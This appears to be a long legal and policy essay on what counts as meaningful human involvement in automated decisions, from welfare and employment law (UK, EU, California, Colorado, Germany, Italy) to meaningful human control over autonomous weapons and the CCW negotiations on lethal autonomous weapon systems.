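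*Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the London public-sector technology body LOTI and the law firm Shoosmiths, describes two roles for human review in data protection law. Review helps determine whether a decision is solely automated, and the law may also require it. If a caseworker properly reviews a denial before it goes out, the special safeguards for solely automated decisions don't apply. If software issues the denial, the caseworker's review afterwards is one of those safeguards.

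Parliament gave the Secretary of State the power to make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement in particular cases, subject to approval by both Houses. A minister could provide, for example, that approving more than a hundred denials at once never counts. This is a sensible way to start with a standard and add rules with experience. But a minister, whose own government runs the benefits system, could also use the power to decide that one click is enough.

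The Act has a weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions are "entirely" automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A process that gave an officer a day to withdraw an automatic decision would pass, even if the officer never looked at it. The test is easy to apply because a court only has to look at how the process works. By contrast, "meaningful involvement" in the main definition must presumably require more than an opportunity. Police forces are subject to the main definition. But if a human meaningfully reconsiders a decision soon afterwards, the police may withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, and the person affected may never learn that there was anything to challenge.

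The ICO published draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, in March 2026. It will inform a statutory code of practice. The legal directory Chambers summarises the ICO's position as requiring "active and genuine" involvement by someone who can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority to change it. According to the law firm Wiggin, the ICO also proposes a broad meaning for "decision", which may make it harder for an office to argue that its score is only preparation for a decision.

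Many organisations seem to fall short of this. The ICO examined the use of automated recruitment tools at more than 30 employers and found that they often relied on the tools without effective human oversight, according to A&O Shearman (2026). SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment* reports that the ICO concluded many employers were probably making solely automated decisions and therefore needed more safeguards than they had. The sample is too small to give a reliable national rate. But the ICO's draft impact assessment, ICO (2026), also refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently, as one would expect when the statute leaves "meaningful" undefined.

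California's privacy regulator wrote the missing content into its rules. The rules cover software that replaces human decision-making or "substantially" replaces it, which means that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if she

- knows how to interpret and use the output to make the decision;
- reviews and analyses the output and any other information relevant to making or changing the decision;
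- has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

The rules bind only businesses, but their test could easily be applied to a welfare office. The caseworker's training records would show whether she could interpret a score of 87, and her computer permissions would show whether she could grant the claim. It is harder to establish whether she analysed anything. The requirement to review other relevant information helps, because the office could hardly maintain that she was involved if the logs showed that she never opened the claimant's payslips. But if a court took that requirement literally, missing a single relevant letter would make a human decision count as automated, so the court would have to decide how much carelessness to excuse.

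An earlier draft of the rules also covered software that "substantially facilitates" a human decision. The regulator dropped those words, so a decision is now exempt if its reviewer meets the test, even if she nearly always agrees with the software.

The Colorado General Assembly used similar criteria to define the "meaningful human review" that a person can request after an adverse outcome. The reviewer must have training and the authority to approve, modify or override the decision. She must understand the output's intended use and main limitations, the kinds of data behind it and the principal factors that produced it. She must also consider "relevant, available primary evidence", so she would have to look at bank statements, for example, rather than a machine's summary of them.

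The reviewer must also be someone who "does not default to the system output". This phrase addresses rubber-stamping more directly than any other in these laws, but it describes a habit, which can't be seen in a single file. To prove that a reviewer defaults to the output, an investigator would need to know what she did in many other cases, especially those where the score was wrong.

Colorado also weakened the right to human review. The 2024 act required human review on appeal, with some exceptions, if it was "technically feasible", which it nearly always is. Under the 2026 act, a company must offer review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". A company could refuse on the grounds that reviewers are expensive, and this argument would be more plausible the more people it had turned down. Until 2030, the attorney general must also give most violators 60 days to correct a violation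 before suing, if he thinks a correction is possible.

### Decisions that only a human may make

Other legislatures have reserved certain decisions for people. Under Italy's Law 132, passed in September 2025, judges in courts that use AI must still make every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and issuing rulings. The law is clear about which human must decide. But it doesn't specify what the judge may take from the software, and a judge who adopts a machine's summary of the evidence has, at least formally, assessed the evidence herself.

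The same law lets Italian public offices use AI to support their decisions but holds the official solely responsible for them. In the welfare office, this would create Elish's moral crumple zone, because the caseworker would answer for every denial even if her manager allowed her 90 seconds per file.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from letting software "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may do so, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. A court can check a decision against this list. If a doctor signed in 1.2 seconds, as Cigna's doctors reportedly did on average, he can't have considered a clinical history. A doctor who opens every document and then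 follows the software anyway would be much harder to catch.

The law also still lets software approve treatment by itself. A welfare statute could copy this by letting software grant a benefit but allowing only a trained caseworker to deny, delay or reduce it, after considering the claimant's statement, records and circumstances. Of the texts considered so far, this one would probably handle the claim scored 87 best. The caseworker would know what to read, and anyone checking the logs could see if she had skipped it. The word "delay" would also cover the claim at the back of the queue, though the office would need a way to distinguish a harmful delay from an ordinary wait.

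According to Khan, Washington State similarly requires physicians to review health insurance denials, and Texas bans the use of algorithms to deny health benefits. The Texas ban avoids the need to define human involvement, because software can play no part in a denial. But it also rules out software that might help a reviewer notice her own mistakes.

Under Article 10(5) of the EU's Platform Work Directive, any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate the account or contract of someone who works through a digital platform, or any decision of "equivalent detriment", "shall be taken by a human being". Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put this into national law. It is unclear from this wording whether someone who approves 200 suspensions in a minute has taken 200 decisions. However, the article also requires platforms to have enough staff to oversee their software, and gives those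 staff authority to override it and protection from dismissal or discipline for doing their job. That protection, which is rare, applies to people who oversee and evaluate the system's decisions, and may not extend to an employee who merely decides whether to close one account.

Germany limits full automation according to the kind of legal question a decision raises. Under section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act, an authority may issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision permits this and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment (room for judgement that courts respect). A lawyer can usually tell from the governing statute whether an official has discretion, so authorities know fairly well in advance what they may automate. But "entirely" has the same weakness as "solely", because the section no longer applies if an official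 clicks to approve the act.

Welfare benefits come under a different provision, section 31a of the tenth book of Germany's Social Code. It allows full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case, and requires the authority to consider relevant facts the claimant provides that the automated process would miss. This helps a claimant with undocumented hardship if she knows to mention it. Both sections seem to be written for software that applies fixed conditions, such as an income limit. A score of 87, by contrast, is a prediction based on other people's claims, and no condition of entitlement depends on it.

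### California's law on dismissals

California's latest attempt shows how a human's role can shrink during drafting. A 2025 bill would have required employers to use a human reviewer when they relied primarily on software to discipline or dismiss someone (AGORA, *California SB 7*, 2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it as "overly broad", though he agreed that unregulated software can harm workers (Elletson, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*, 2025). The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, tried again with SB 947, which Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 and which applies from 1 July 2027.

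An early version of SB 947, as summarised by the California Legislature, required an employer that used software even "to assist" in such a decision to have a human investigate independently and compile supporting information. By June 2026, according to a later analysis by the Legislature, the bill required the investigation only if the employer "primarily relies" on the software. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), drops the investigation and instead requires the employer to "direct a human to corroborate the decision". The human may use the same data that the software used to produce its output.

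Suppose software recommends dismissing a warehouse worker because she scanned too few parcels. A manager opens the scanning records, sees that the number is low and corroborates the dismissal. He has checked the software's arithmetic but hasn't learned that her scanner was broken for two weeks. An independent investigation would probably have included talking to her. The final text lists witness interviews, personnel files and peer reviews as possible sources, but it doesn't require the manager to use any of them.

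The duty also depends on the words "primarily relies", which the legislature left undefined, as National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026) points out. An employer can argue that it relied at least as much on a supervisor's opinion. The legislature partly dealt with this by shifting the burden of proof once someone shows that the employer used software in the decision. The employer must then prove either that it did not primarily rely on the software or that it followed the rules. This provision is strong, but it appears to contain a drafting error. It refers to a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", whereas the duties apply to a "disciplinary or termination decision". An employer that dismissed staff to save money, rather than to punish them, could argue that the burden never shifted.

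An employer that breaks the law faces a $500 penalty per violation. The successive versions collected in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators removed a worker's right to sue for damages, so enforcement falls mainly to the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. According to the National Law Review, workers may still try to sue under a separate California statute that lets them enforce the labour code on the state's behalf.

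The law also covers public employers. If the welfare office were in California and used software to measure its caseworkers' productivity, a caseworker dismissed for working too slowly would have a right to human corroboration, but the law would give no rights to the claimant whose file she was reading.

### Equipping an overseer under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates overseers' preparation more than their decisions. Article 14 requires the provider, the company that supplies a high-risk system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation using the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority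 and support.

For the benefit denial, the software company would have to explain when its scores are unreliable and include a way to override them. The office would have to train its caseworkers and let them use the override. A regulator can check most of this by inspecting manuals, training records and the screen, so the duties do fairly well on evidence. But neither article requires a caseworker to examine a claim before a denial goes out. The office could comply by having one trained person watch a dashboard while the software refused thousands of claims. Except for certain biometric matches, the articles don't give a human final authority over the decision.

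Laux and Ruschemeier criticise the Act's provision on automation bias because it places the duty on the provider, which controls neither the caseworker's workload nor her targets. It is also unclear what the provider must do beyond displaying a warning, at least until technical standards under the Act add detail.

Article 14(5) is far more exact. Nobody may act on a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as one that picks out a face in a crowd, unless at least two qualified people have separately verified and confirmed it. According to *Recital 73* in the Act's preamble (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the two may work for the same organisation, one of them may be the system's operator, and automatic log entries can be enough to record their checks.

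The logs would record that two people confirmed the match, but not whether either looked carefully. A close resemblance is likely to mislead both people, since they have seen the same photographs and know that the software found a match. If each person misses 20 per cent of false matches, both would miss 4 per cent if their mistakes were independent, but the true figure will probably lie between 4 and 20 per cent. Hiding the first person's answer from the second would help. The requirement also has a large exception, since it doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

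The table compares how far these texts provide for the five conditions for real authority.

| Text | Power to depart | Information | Competence | Time | Freedom from penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Act | No | No | No | No | No |
| European guidelines on Article 22 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| California's privacy rules | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Colorado's "meaningful human review" | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
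| Platform Work Directive, for overseers | Yes | No | Yes | Indirectly | Yes |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Perhaps | No |

Drafters have mostly included requirements that an organisation can write into a job description. Requiring enough time and freedom from penalty would burden the organisation more, because it would affect how many files each person handles and how managers judge her. A regulator could argue that a caseload of 60 files a day deprives a caseworker of the "necessary support" under the AI Act, but the office could reasonably reply that "support" means training and technical help. Khan describes SB 1011, a Californian bill on critical infrastructure that once prohibited performance measures likely to pressure workers into accepting a model's recommendations. A later version drops that prohibition but keeps workers' "unimpeded authority" to override the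 model.

### Why organisations add nominal reviewers

If a human's presence takes a decision outside the law, an organisation can save money by adding a person who does very little. Suppose that a British welfare office denies 100,000 claims a year and that a proper review takes 30 minutes. It has three options:

| Arrangement | Staff time a year | Claims properly reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Software decides; 5 per cent of claimants ask for a human | 2,500 hours | 5,000 |
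| A caseworker spends five seconds approving each denial | About 140 hours | None |
| A caseworker properly reviews each denial | 50,000 hours | 100,000 |

The five-second approval doesn't meet the UK's test, but the office may expect nobody to find out. It would then avoid the expense of real review and the duty to offer human intervention to people who ask. Claimants would be worse off than if the office had openly let software decide, since at least some of them would then have reached a human with time to read the file. Khan similarly warns that "even a cursory review can become an escape clause" in American bills under which any human review, of a healthcare document for example, removes the duty to disclose that a business used AI.

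New York's test and the word "entirely" in Germany's section 35a are the weakest safeguards against token human approval, because neither describes what the human must do. The definitions in California's privacy rules and the ICO's draft guidance are better, since a five-second approval clearly doesn't meet them. But someone must discover the failure, and the person who was denied a benefit or a job usually can't. The Amsterdam appeal court's approach to Uber and the burden of proof in SB 947 help by making the organisation produce the evidence, but only once a case reaches a court or a regulator.

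Colorado's threshold and the AI Act's treatment of profiling reduce the incentive to add a caseworker who only clicks to approve. Under both, a score used to deny a claim remains regulated whether or not a caseworker approves the result. A drafter could extend this idea to claimants' rights by giving everyone whose denial involved a score an explanation and a chance to ask for a proper review. The office would then have no legal reason to pretend that a human had decided. It would still need staff for those reviews, but an exception like Colorado's "commercially reasonable" would let it avoid providing them.

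## Meaningful human control over weapons

These civil statutes don't apply to the munition's operator, but campaigners against autonomous weapons encountered the problem of people having control in name only before most of the statutes existed. In 2013 they began to demand "meaningful human control". Diplomats and philosophers adopted the phrase, but Liu and Xu report in *Human-controllable AI* (2025) that it still has no universally accepted definition.

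### What Article 36 wanted to rule out

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from *Killer Robots* (2013), in which the British campaign group Article 36 criticised its government's policy. In March 2013 a defence minister had promised the House of Lords that weapons would "always be under human control". Article 36 contrasted this with a 2011 doctrine note from his own ministry, which described a drone that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds. According to the note, letting the drone fire on the basis of its own sensors would be "only a small technical step", and entirely legal if the system properly assessed the requirements of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. Such a drone would work much like the search munition.

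The promise and the note are compatible if "human control" means only that somebody decided where the weapon would go and what it would look for. Ministers seemed to accept roughly that for some weapons. In a debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013), one of them told MPs that a few British defensive systems had an automatic mode, but that a person always set its parameters. Article 36 had already argued that setting parameters is not enough, since people would do that even for a fully autonomous weapon. Article 36 (2015) added that control must be more than pressing a button when a computer gives the instruction. The word "meaningful" was therefore meant to exclude automatic human approval as well as fully autonomous weapons.

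The group wanted control over each individual attack, with at least three requirements:

- *Information.* The operator and the planners know enough about the target area, the reason the system proposed an object as a target, the aims of the mission and the weapon's likely effects there.
- *Action.* A human takes a positive step to start the attack.
- *Accountability.* Those who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the result.

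The munition's operator took a positive step when he launched it, and his army can hold him accountable for that. He lacks information, because he doesn't know which vehicle the munition will match or who will be standing next to it. But the group Article 36 accepted that one attack may include several targets. If the launch starts a single attack on any launchers in the area, he may need to know only about the area. The group held that control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out several attacks that each need fresh consideration. The test therefore depends on where one attack ends and the next begins. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions helps a little by forbidding armies to bombard several clearly separate military targets in a town as if they were one. In open country, a commander has more freedom to call a long search one attack.

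Article 36 also had a deeper objection to the doctrine note, which had treated legal compliance as a difficult software-testing problem. IHL forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and no formula determines when harm becomes excessive. The group believed that this decision requires moral judgment, and that the law gets its force from people who could break it and choose not to. An engineer could avoid the balancing by programming the munition not to attack when it detects anyone near the launcher. That would answer part of the objection if the sensor could detect people reliably, but the launcher's own crew would often be close enough to trigger the rule and prevent the attack.

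### Two lists of elements

In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre started from how soldiers control existing weapons. Scharre had led the Pentagon group that drafted the first American directive on autonomous weapons in 2012. The paper identifies three elements of meaningful human control. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their actions are lawful. Proper design, testing and training enable them to control the weapon effectively.

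In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for Article 36, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes (2016) listed four elements of control: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user about the aim, the weapon and the context; timely human judgment and action, with the potential to intervene in time; and accountability to a certain standard. They thought people exercise control before, during and after hostilities, so a careful weapons review and a later inquiry would both contribute to it.

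The lists overlap a good deal, but they can lead to different conclusions about a munition without a radio link. Horowitz and Scharre do not list the ability to intervene after launch, so an operator who understood the weapon and had good intelligence about an empty valley could satisfy all three of their elements and then lose contact. Roff and Moyes would presumably object that nobody could intervene in time, unless the flight was so short that there was nothing to intervene in.

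How long the munition searches matters under either list, because the operator's information gets old. Even if he knew about every vehicle in the search area at launch, a car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour could enter it from up to 40 kilometres away during a forty-minute search. With a five-minute search, that distance falls to 5 kilometres, and he could plausibly check most of the roads. Neither list contains a number, and "enough information" is still a standard. But Horowitz and Scharre tie it to lawfulness, so the operator at least knows what the information is for.

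### Tracking and tracing

Two philosophers at Delft, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, tried to explain what such lists have in common in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They began with John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. As Liu and Xu summarise it, a person is responsible for an action if the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons for and against acting and is the person's own. For Fischer and Ravizza, this mechanism is ordinarily the person's deliberation. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven applied the idea to systems of people and machines and derived two conditions.

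*Tracking* requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings. One test is whether the system would behave differently if those reasons or facts changed. *Tracing* requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects.

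To apply tracking to the munition, suppose it has found a launcher, or something like one, and one thing has changed since the munition was launched.

| Change since launch | No radio link | Sends an image and waits for permission |
|---|---|---|
| The launcher has left the area | Does not dive | Does not dive |
| A bus of similar shape has arrived | Dives if the match is close enough | Operator may notice |
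| A family has stopped beside the launcher | Dives | Operator can refuse |
| The crew is surrendering | Dives | Operator can refuse if the image shows it |
| A ceasefire has begun | Dives | Operator can refuse if he has heard |

Without a link to an operator, the munition responds only to whether something resembling a launcher is there. That may be enough in an empty desert, where other considerations seldom arise, but it is far from enough in a town. The same munition can therefore meet the condition in one place and fail it in another, so a legislature cannot ensure that the condition is met by certifying the hardware. With a link, the operator can respond to the other considerations, but only to what the camera shows him and only if he has time to look. The version that dives after eight seconds unless he aborts falls between these two cases.

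The condition also needs a rule about whose reasons count, because the phrase "relevant moral reasons" doesn't specify this. If an operator wanted to hit a launcher in a village that his commander had told him to spare, a weapon that did what the operator wanted would be tracking the wrong reasons. A drafter could specify the duties in IHL and the commander's lawful orders, which are at least written down.

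Tracing can be hard to satisfy because the necessary knowledge may be spread over several people. The engineers know how often the sensor mistakes a bus for a launcher but not where the army will use it. The commander knows the valley but perhaps only the manufacturer's headline figure for accuracy. The operator knows when he launched the munition. No single person understands what it is likely to do in this valley. The army could meet the condition by giving the commander test results from similar terrain and training him to interpret them. The army would fail the condition again if the supplier changed the recognition software a week before the strike and sent him no new results.

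Tracing is meant to close the responsibility gap by requiring that someone be a fair person to blame before the weapon is used, so the army cannot simply pick one afterwards. Appointing a "responsible officer" who has never seen the test data would not meet this requirement, so tracing is fairly hard to satisfy in name only. It also leaves evidence in training records, test reports and software versions. Tracking concerns what the munition would have done in other circumstances, so a court could learn little about it from a single strike. Engineers can test tracking on a range by adding a bus or a dummy family, but only for the changes they think of.

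### Agreement without a shared meaning

Rebecca Crootof, who co-wrote *Humans in the Loop*, argued in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016) that states agree on the phrase largely because it is imprecise. One state might take it to require informed human approval of everything the weapon does. Another might be satisfied with a veto, and a third might think that programming the weapon is enough control. The first state would accept only the munition that waits for permission, the second would also accept the one that dives after eight seconds, and the third would accept all three versions. Yet all of them could sign a treaty requiring meaningful human control and believe they were complying.

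"Meaningful human control" is hard to define partly because people stopped specifying what humans should control. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, points out that the advocacy group Article 36 had asked for control over individual attacks, but others repeated the phrase without those words. It could then mean control over the weapon system, its critical functions or each attack. For example, a navy that can switch its guns off has control over the weapon system, even if nobody considers any particular shot.

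Campaigners also used the phrase to define the weapons they wanted to ban. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), which Human Rights Watch and Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic wrote for delegates in Geneva, defines fully autonomous weapons as those that would select and engage targets without meaningful human control. Under that definition, if it is unclear what the phrase means, it is also unclear which weapons a ban would cover. A manufacturer would need to resolve that uncertainty before spending money on a design.

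Crootof wanted to keep the phrase "meaningful human control". She saw advantages in an imprecise standard for a technology that is still changing, since states can agree on it early and work out its content later. Judges would supply less of that content than they have for "reasonable care", because courts hear very few cases about targeting. Most would come from what armed forces do and say they are doing, and armed forces would have an interest in interpreting the standard permissively.

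Her remedy was to treat the existing duties in IHL as a minimum: attackers must distinguish civilians from military targets, avoid disproportionate harm and take feasible precautions. A requirement of human control may add to those duties but should not be interpreted in a way that conflicts with them. If they do conflict, the duties to protect civilians come first. For example, if a munition made fewer mistakes than its operators, an army could not use the requirement of human control to insist that humans select the targets.

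The floor prevents the phrase "meaningful human control" from making things worse for civilians. It does little to settle how much control is enough, because attacks already had to meet those duties, and a sufficiently accurate weapon might meet them without human supervision. Someone who wants a human to decide for the sake of dignity would also reject her order of priority. A drafter could still use the proposal as a clause on how to resolve conflicts, alongside a separate definition of control.

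### Shared control, existing weapons and absent humans

Ekelhof's research on targeting suggests another objection. If dozens of people shape a strike over weeks or months, it may be a mistake to look for control in the person who launches the weapon. Roff and Moyes's account can accommodate much of this objection because it includes what people do before hostilities. But contributions from many people don't necessarily add up to control. Staff who approved launchers as a type of target in March cannot have considered the family that stops beside one in May. Sharing control among many people can also hide its gradual loss. Enemark, in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, told a UK parliamentary committee that handing more functions to AI might reduce human control to an unacceptable level well before a weapon became fully autonomous. A law that required only some human control would permit each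 step of that reduction.

Many existing weapons that armies regard as ordinary would also fail a strict test. Article 36 itself mentioned ships' anti-missile guns and "sensor-fuzed" weapons such as the SMArt 155, an artillery shell whose submunitions scan for armoured vehicles as they fall. The gunners who fire the shell don't choose which vehicles the submunitions strike. Horowitz and Scharre thought that a definition sets too high a standard if most existing weapons would fail it, and they took current practice as the baseline.

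That baseline is sensible for winning the consent of armed forces, but it assumes that current practice is acceptable. States have sometimes decided otherwise. In 1997 they agreed to ban anti-personnel mines, which many armies then stocked, although several countries near Russia announced in 2025 that they were leaving that treaty. A drafter can also distinguish weapons by how large an area they search and for how long. Defenders of sensor-fuzed shells argue that the user understands the sensor and controls where and for how long it operates. The shell's submunitions search a small patch of ground for seconds, while the munition searches a large area for forty minutes. A test based on area and time could allow the shell and restrict the munition, though someone would have to choose and defend the limits.

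The last objection concerns tracking. If a weapon responded well enough to every relevant reason, it would meet the condition even if no human were present, or even awake, at the time of the strike. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would largely accept this, since they wanted an account of control that doesn't depend on a person directly operating the weapon. They can add that a person's presence guarantees little, as the 20-second approvals that officers described to +972 Magazine suggest, and that tracing still requires a person who understands the weapon. This is a good reply for a legislator who only wants to protect civilians or keep someone answerable. It will not satisfy anyone who agrees with Heyns that a person must judge the reasons for each killing, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account allows a machine to apply human reasons without any human considering them at the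 time. A more exact definition would not settle this disagreement, because it is about what control is for.

### The American formula

The United States has avoided the phrase "meaningful human control". The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, instead requires developers to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

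Each part of that formula is looser than its counterpart in "meaningful human control over individual attacks". A commander can exercise judgment before the launch, whereas control suggests some power over what happens afterwards. "The use of force" can refer to a whole operation. In a 2018 paper for the talks in Geneva, the US government said that the appropriate level can differ between weapons, types of warfare and functions of the same weapon. The British government later chose similar wording. In its defence AI strategy, as described in UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons*, it rejects weapons that select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement".

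The directive permits some weapons to select and engage targets without a human in the loop, and sets rules for how the Pentagon may develop and field them. Developers must test a weapon under realistic conditions. It must complete its attacks within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions, or else stop or ask the operator for more input. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls. Three senior officials must approve the weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the armed forces receive it. Weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected are exempt from this review, as are some supervised systems that defend bases and ships. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review in an urgent military need.

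The munition without a radio link could pass because it searches a set area and stops after forty minutes. The officials might still refuse it if it performed badly in tests, or approve it for use at sea but not near towns.

As a definition, the formula is more useful to the developers than to the operator. The developers know which tests and signatures they need, and records will show whether they got them. The operator knows from the formula that he must use judgment, but not how much he needs to know about the valley. The directive's main duty also concerns design, so a weapon can meet it even if nobody exercises the judgment it allows, although the directive separately requires users to act with appropriate care and within the law of war. Because the directive is internal policy, the Pentagon can rewrite it, and people injured by a strike cannot sue to enforce it.

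The Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, surveyed officials working on ten Pentagon AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Officials on four projects said the project's requirements were not aligned with the department's tenets for responsible AI, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use. Those tenets come from a 2021 memo with less authority than a directive, and some of the projects were at an early stage, so the survey is only weak evidence about compliance with Directive 3000.09.

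### The revision of 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), doesn't mention human judgment. It calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", and for consistency with a policy of removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. The same policy requires AI to be "controllable", which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. If the Pentagon applied that definition literally to each weapon in flight, a munition that nobody can contact would fail it, though it could pass under the 2023 directive. The law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*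 (2026) that the order could herald a major change in policy on autonomous warfare.

The Pentagon had already revised its doctrine on choosing targets. It approved the new edition in April 2026 without announcing it, according to a June Bloomberg News article carried by NDTV. The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating each action. A new chapter on the future predicts "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the human on the loop. It adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous systems".

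This is a forecast, not permission to use any particular weapon. The authors also warn against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and hold commanders responsible for what happens in their area. They write that AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas that need unambiguous ethical guidelines, but they don't provide any.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The practice the official described is stricter than the directive, which allows weapons to do both. The statement is also hard to reconcile with the automatic modes of the Navy's Phalanx gun, unless the official did not count the gun's software as AI or its firing as a critical decision. The statement is not binding, and the department can decide which decisions count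 as "critical."

The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. The press seems not to have reported a revised directive by early December, and Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, an account of the September talks in Geneva, still described the January 2023 version. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or may have issued a new text without publicity, as it did with the targeting doctrine.

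Congress may be the first to define "appropriate levels of human judgment". The phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In June the Senate Armed Services Committee included a definition in its draft of the annual defence bill. The draft would require the Pentagon to "ensure personnel exercise" such judgment, whereas the directive only requires designs that allow it. Weapons would need human supervision, a way to intervene in or end an attack, a fail-safe that permits manual control, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target.

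It would be difficult for the munition without a radio link to meet most of these. Its maker could argue that the forty-minute limit is a method of ending the attack, but nobody can supervise the munition or take manual control of it, and the impact would probably destroy the record of why it selected a vehicle. The bill was apparently unfinished in early December, when Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported doubts in Congress about another of the bill's proposals, a new command for autonomous warfare.

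## Attempts to write human control of force into law

A definition that Congress adopted would bind only American forces. Diplomats in Geneva have been working on an international one under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties, which include the main military powers, decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. In 2023 they asked a Group of Governmental Experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), "without prejudging its nature". The group therefore had to draft text that might become a treaty, although its members disagreed about whether they wanted one.

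The experts met for 30 days over three years. Their Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised a "rolling text" as the talks went on. The version of 18 December 2025 was fairly detailed, but the report that the group adopted on 4 September 2026 kept only some of that detail.

### Which weapons the text covers

The December version of GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Paragraph 25 of the adopted report, quoted in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), describes weapons and components "operating together" that can do the same "in a way that results in loss of life".

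The search munition without a radio link is a LAWS under either version. The December text also addressed British ministers' 2013 argument that a person always sets the weapon's parameters. Under that text, a weapon could still meet the definition even if a person had set the parameters of its target.

The new words about loss of life could have let an army argue that its munition was not covered because it was meant to destroy vehicles, not people. To prevent this, the chair put an understanding on record a few hours before the group adopted the report. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he explained that the words "is capable of" apply to everything after them, including the manner of engagement. A weapon's purpose and primary function do not matter, and the group had declined proposals based on them. A munition that can kill a launcher's crew is therefore covered, even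 if its makers designed it only to destroy the launcher.

A capability test is more practical than a test based on use because it always covers a gun with automatic modes, such as the Navy's Phalanx, however the crew sets it. Inspectors can also test a weapon's capabilities themselves, but they would have to take the manufacturer's word for its intended use.

The international lawyer Aurel Sari thinks the new wording covers too much, or at least leaves its scope uncertain. He gives the example of a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the two were not "functionally integrated" under the old wording, but they do operate together. In a network of sensors, analytical software and launchers, one sensor may find the target today and another tomorrow, so it isn't always possible to say in advance which combination is the weapon. The word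 "capable" adds to the problem, since a radar might count as part of a weapon merely because it could contribute to targeting. States might then have to review the radar under Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol, which requires them to review the legality of new weapons. The chair maintained that "operating together" meant the same as "functionally integrated" while avoiding terms that delegations understood differently.

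Sari is probably right that the scope has grown, since lawyers tend to assume that negotiators who change a phrase mean something by it. He also accepts that a wide definition isn't necessarily a flaw. The wider definition makes no difference to the munition, whose sensor, software and warhead share one casing, but for a network it would cover the intelligence-sorting software that concerned Ekelhof. The disadvantage is that an army buying a radar may not know whether the rules apply to the radar.

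### A group people chose or a class the weapon searches

Paragraph 25 also distinguishes between two ways of specifying a weapon's targets. The chair explained that a "specific group of targets" is one that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. With a category or class of targets, the system determines which objects within it to engage. Giving a weapon a class of targets does not take it out of the definition.

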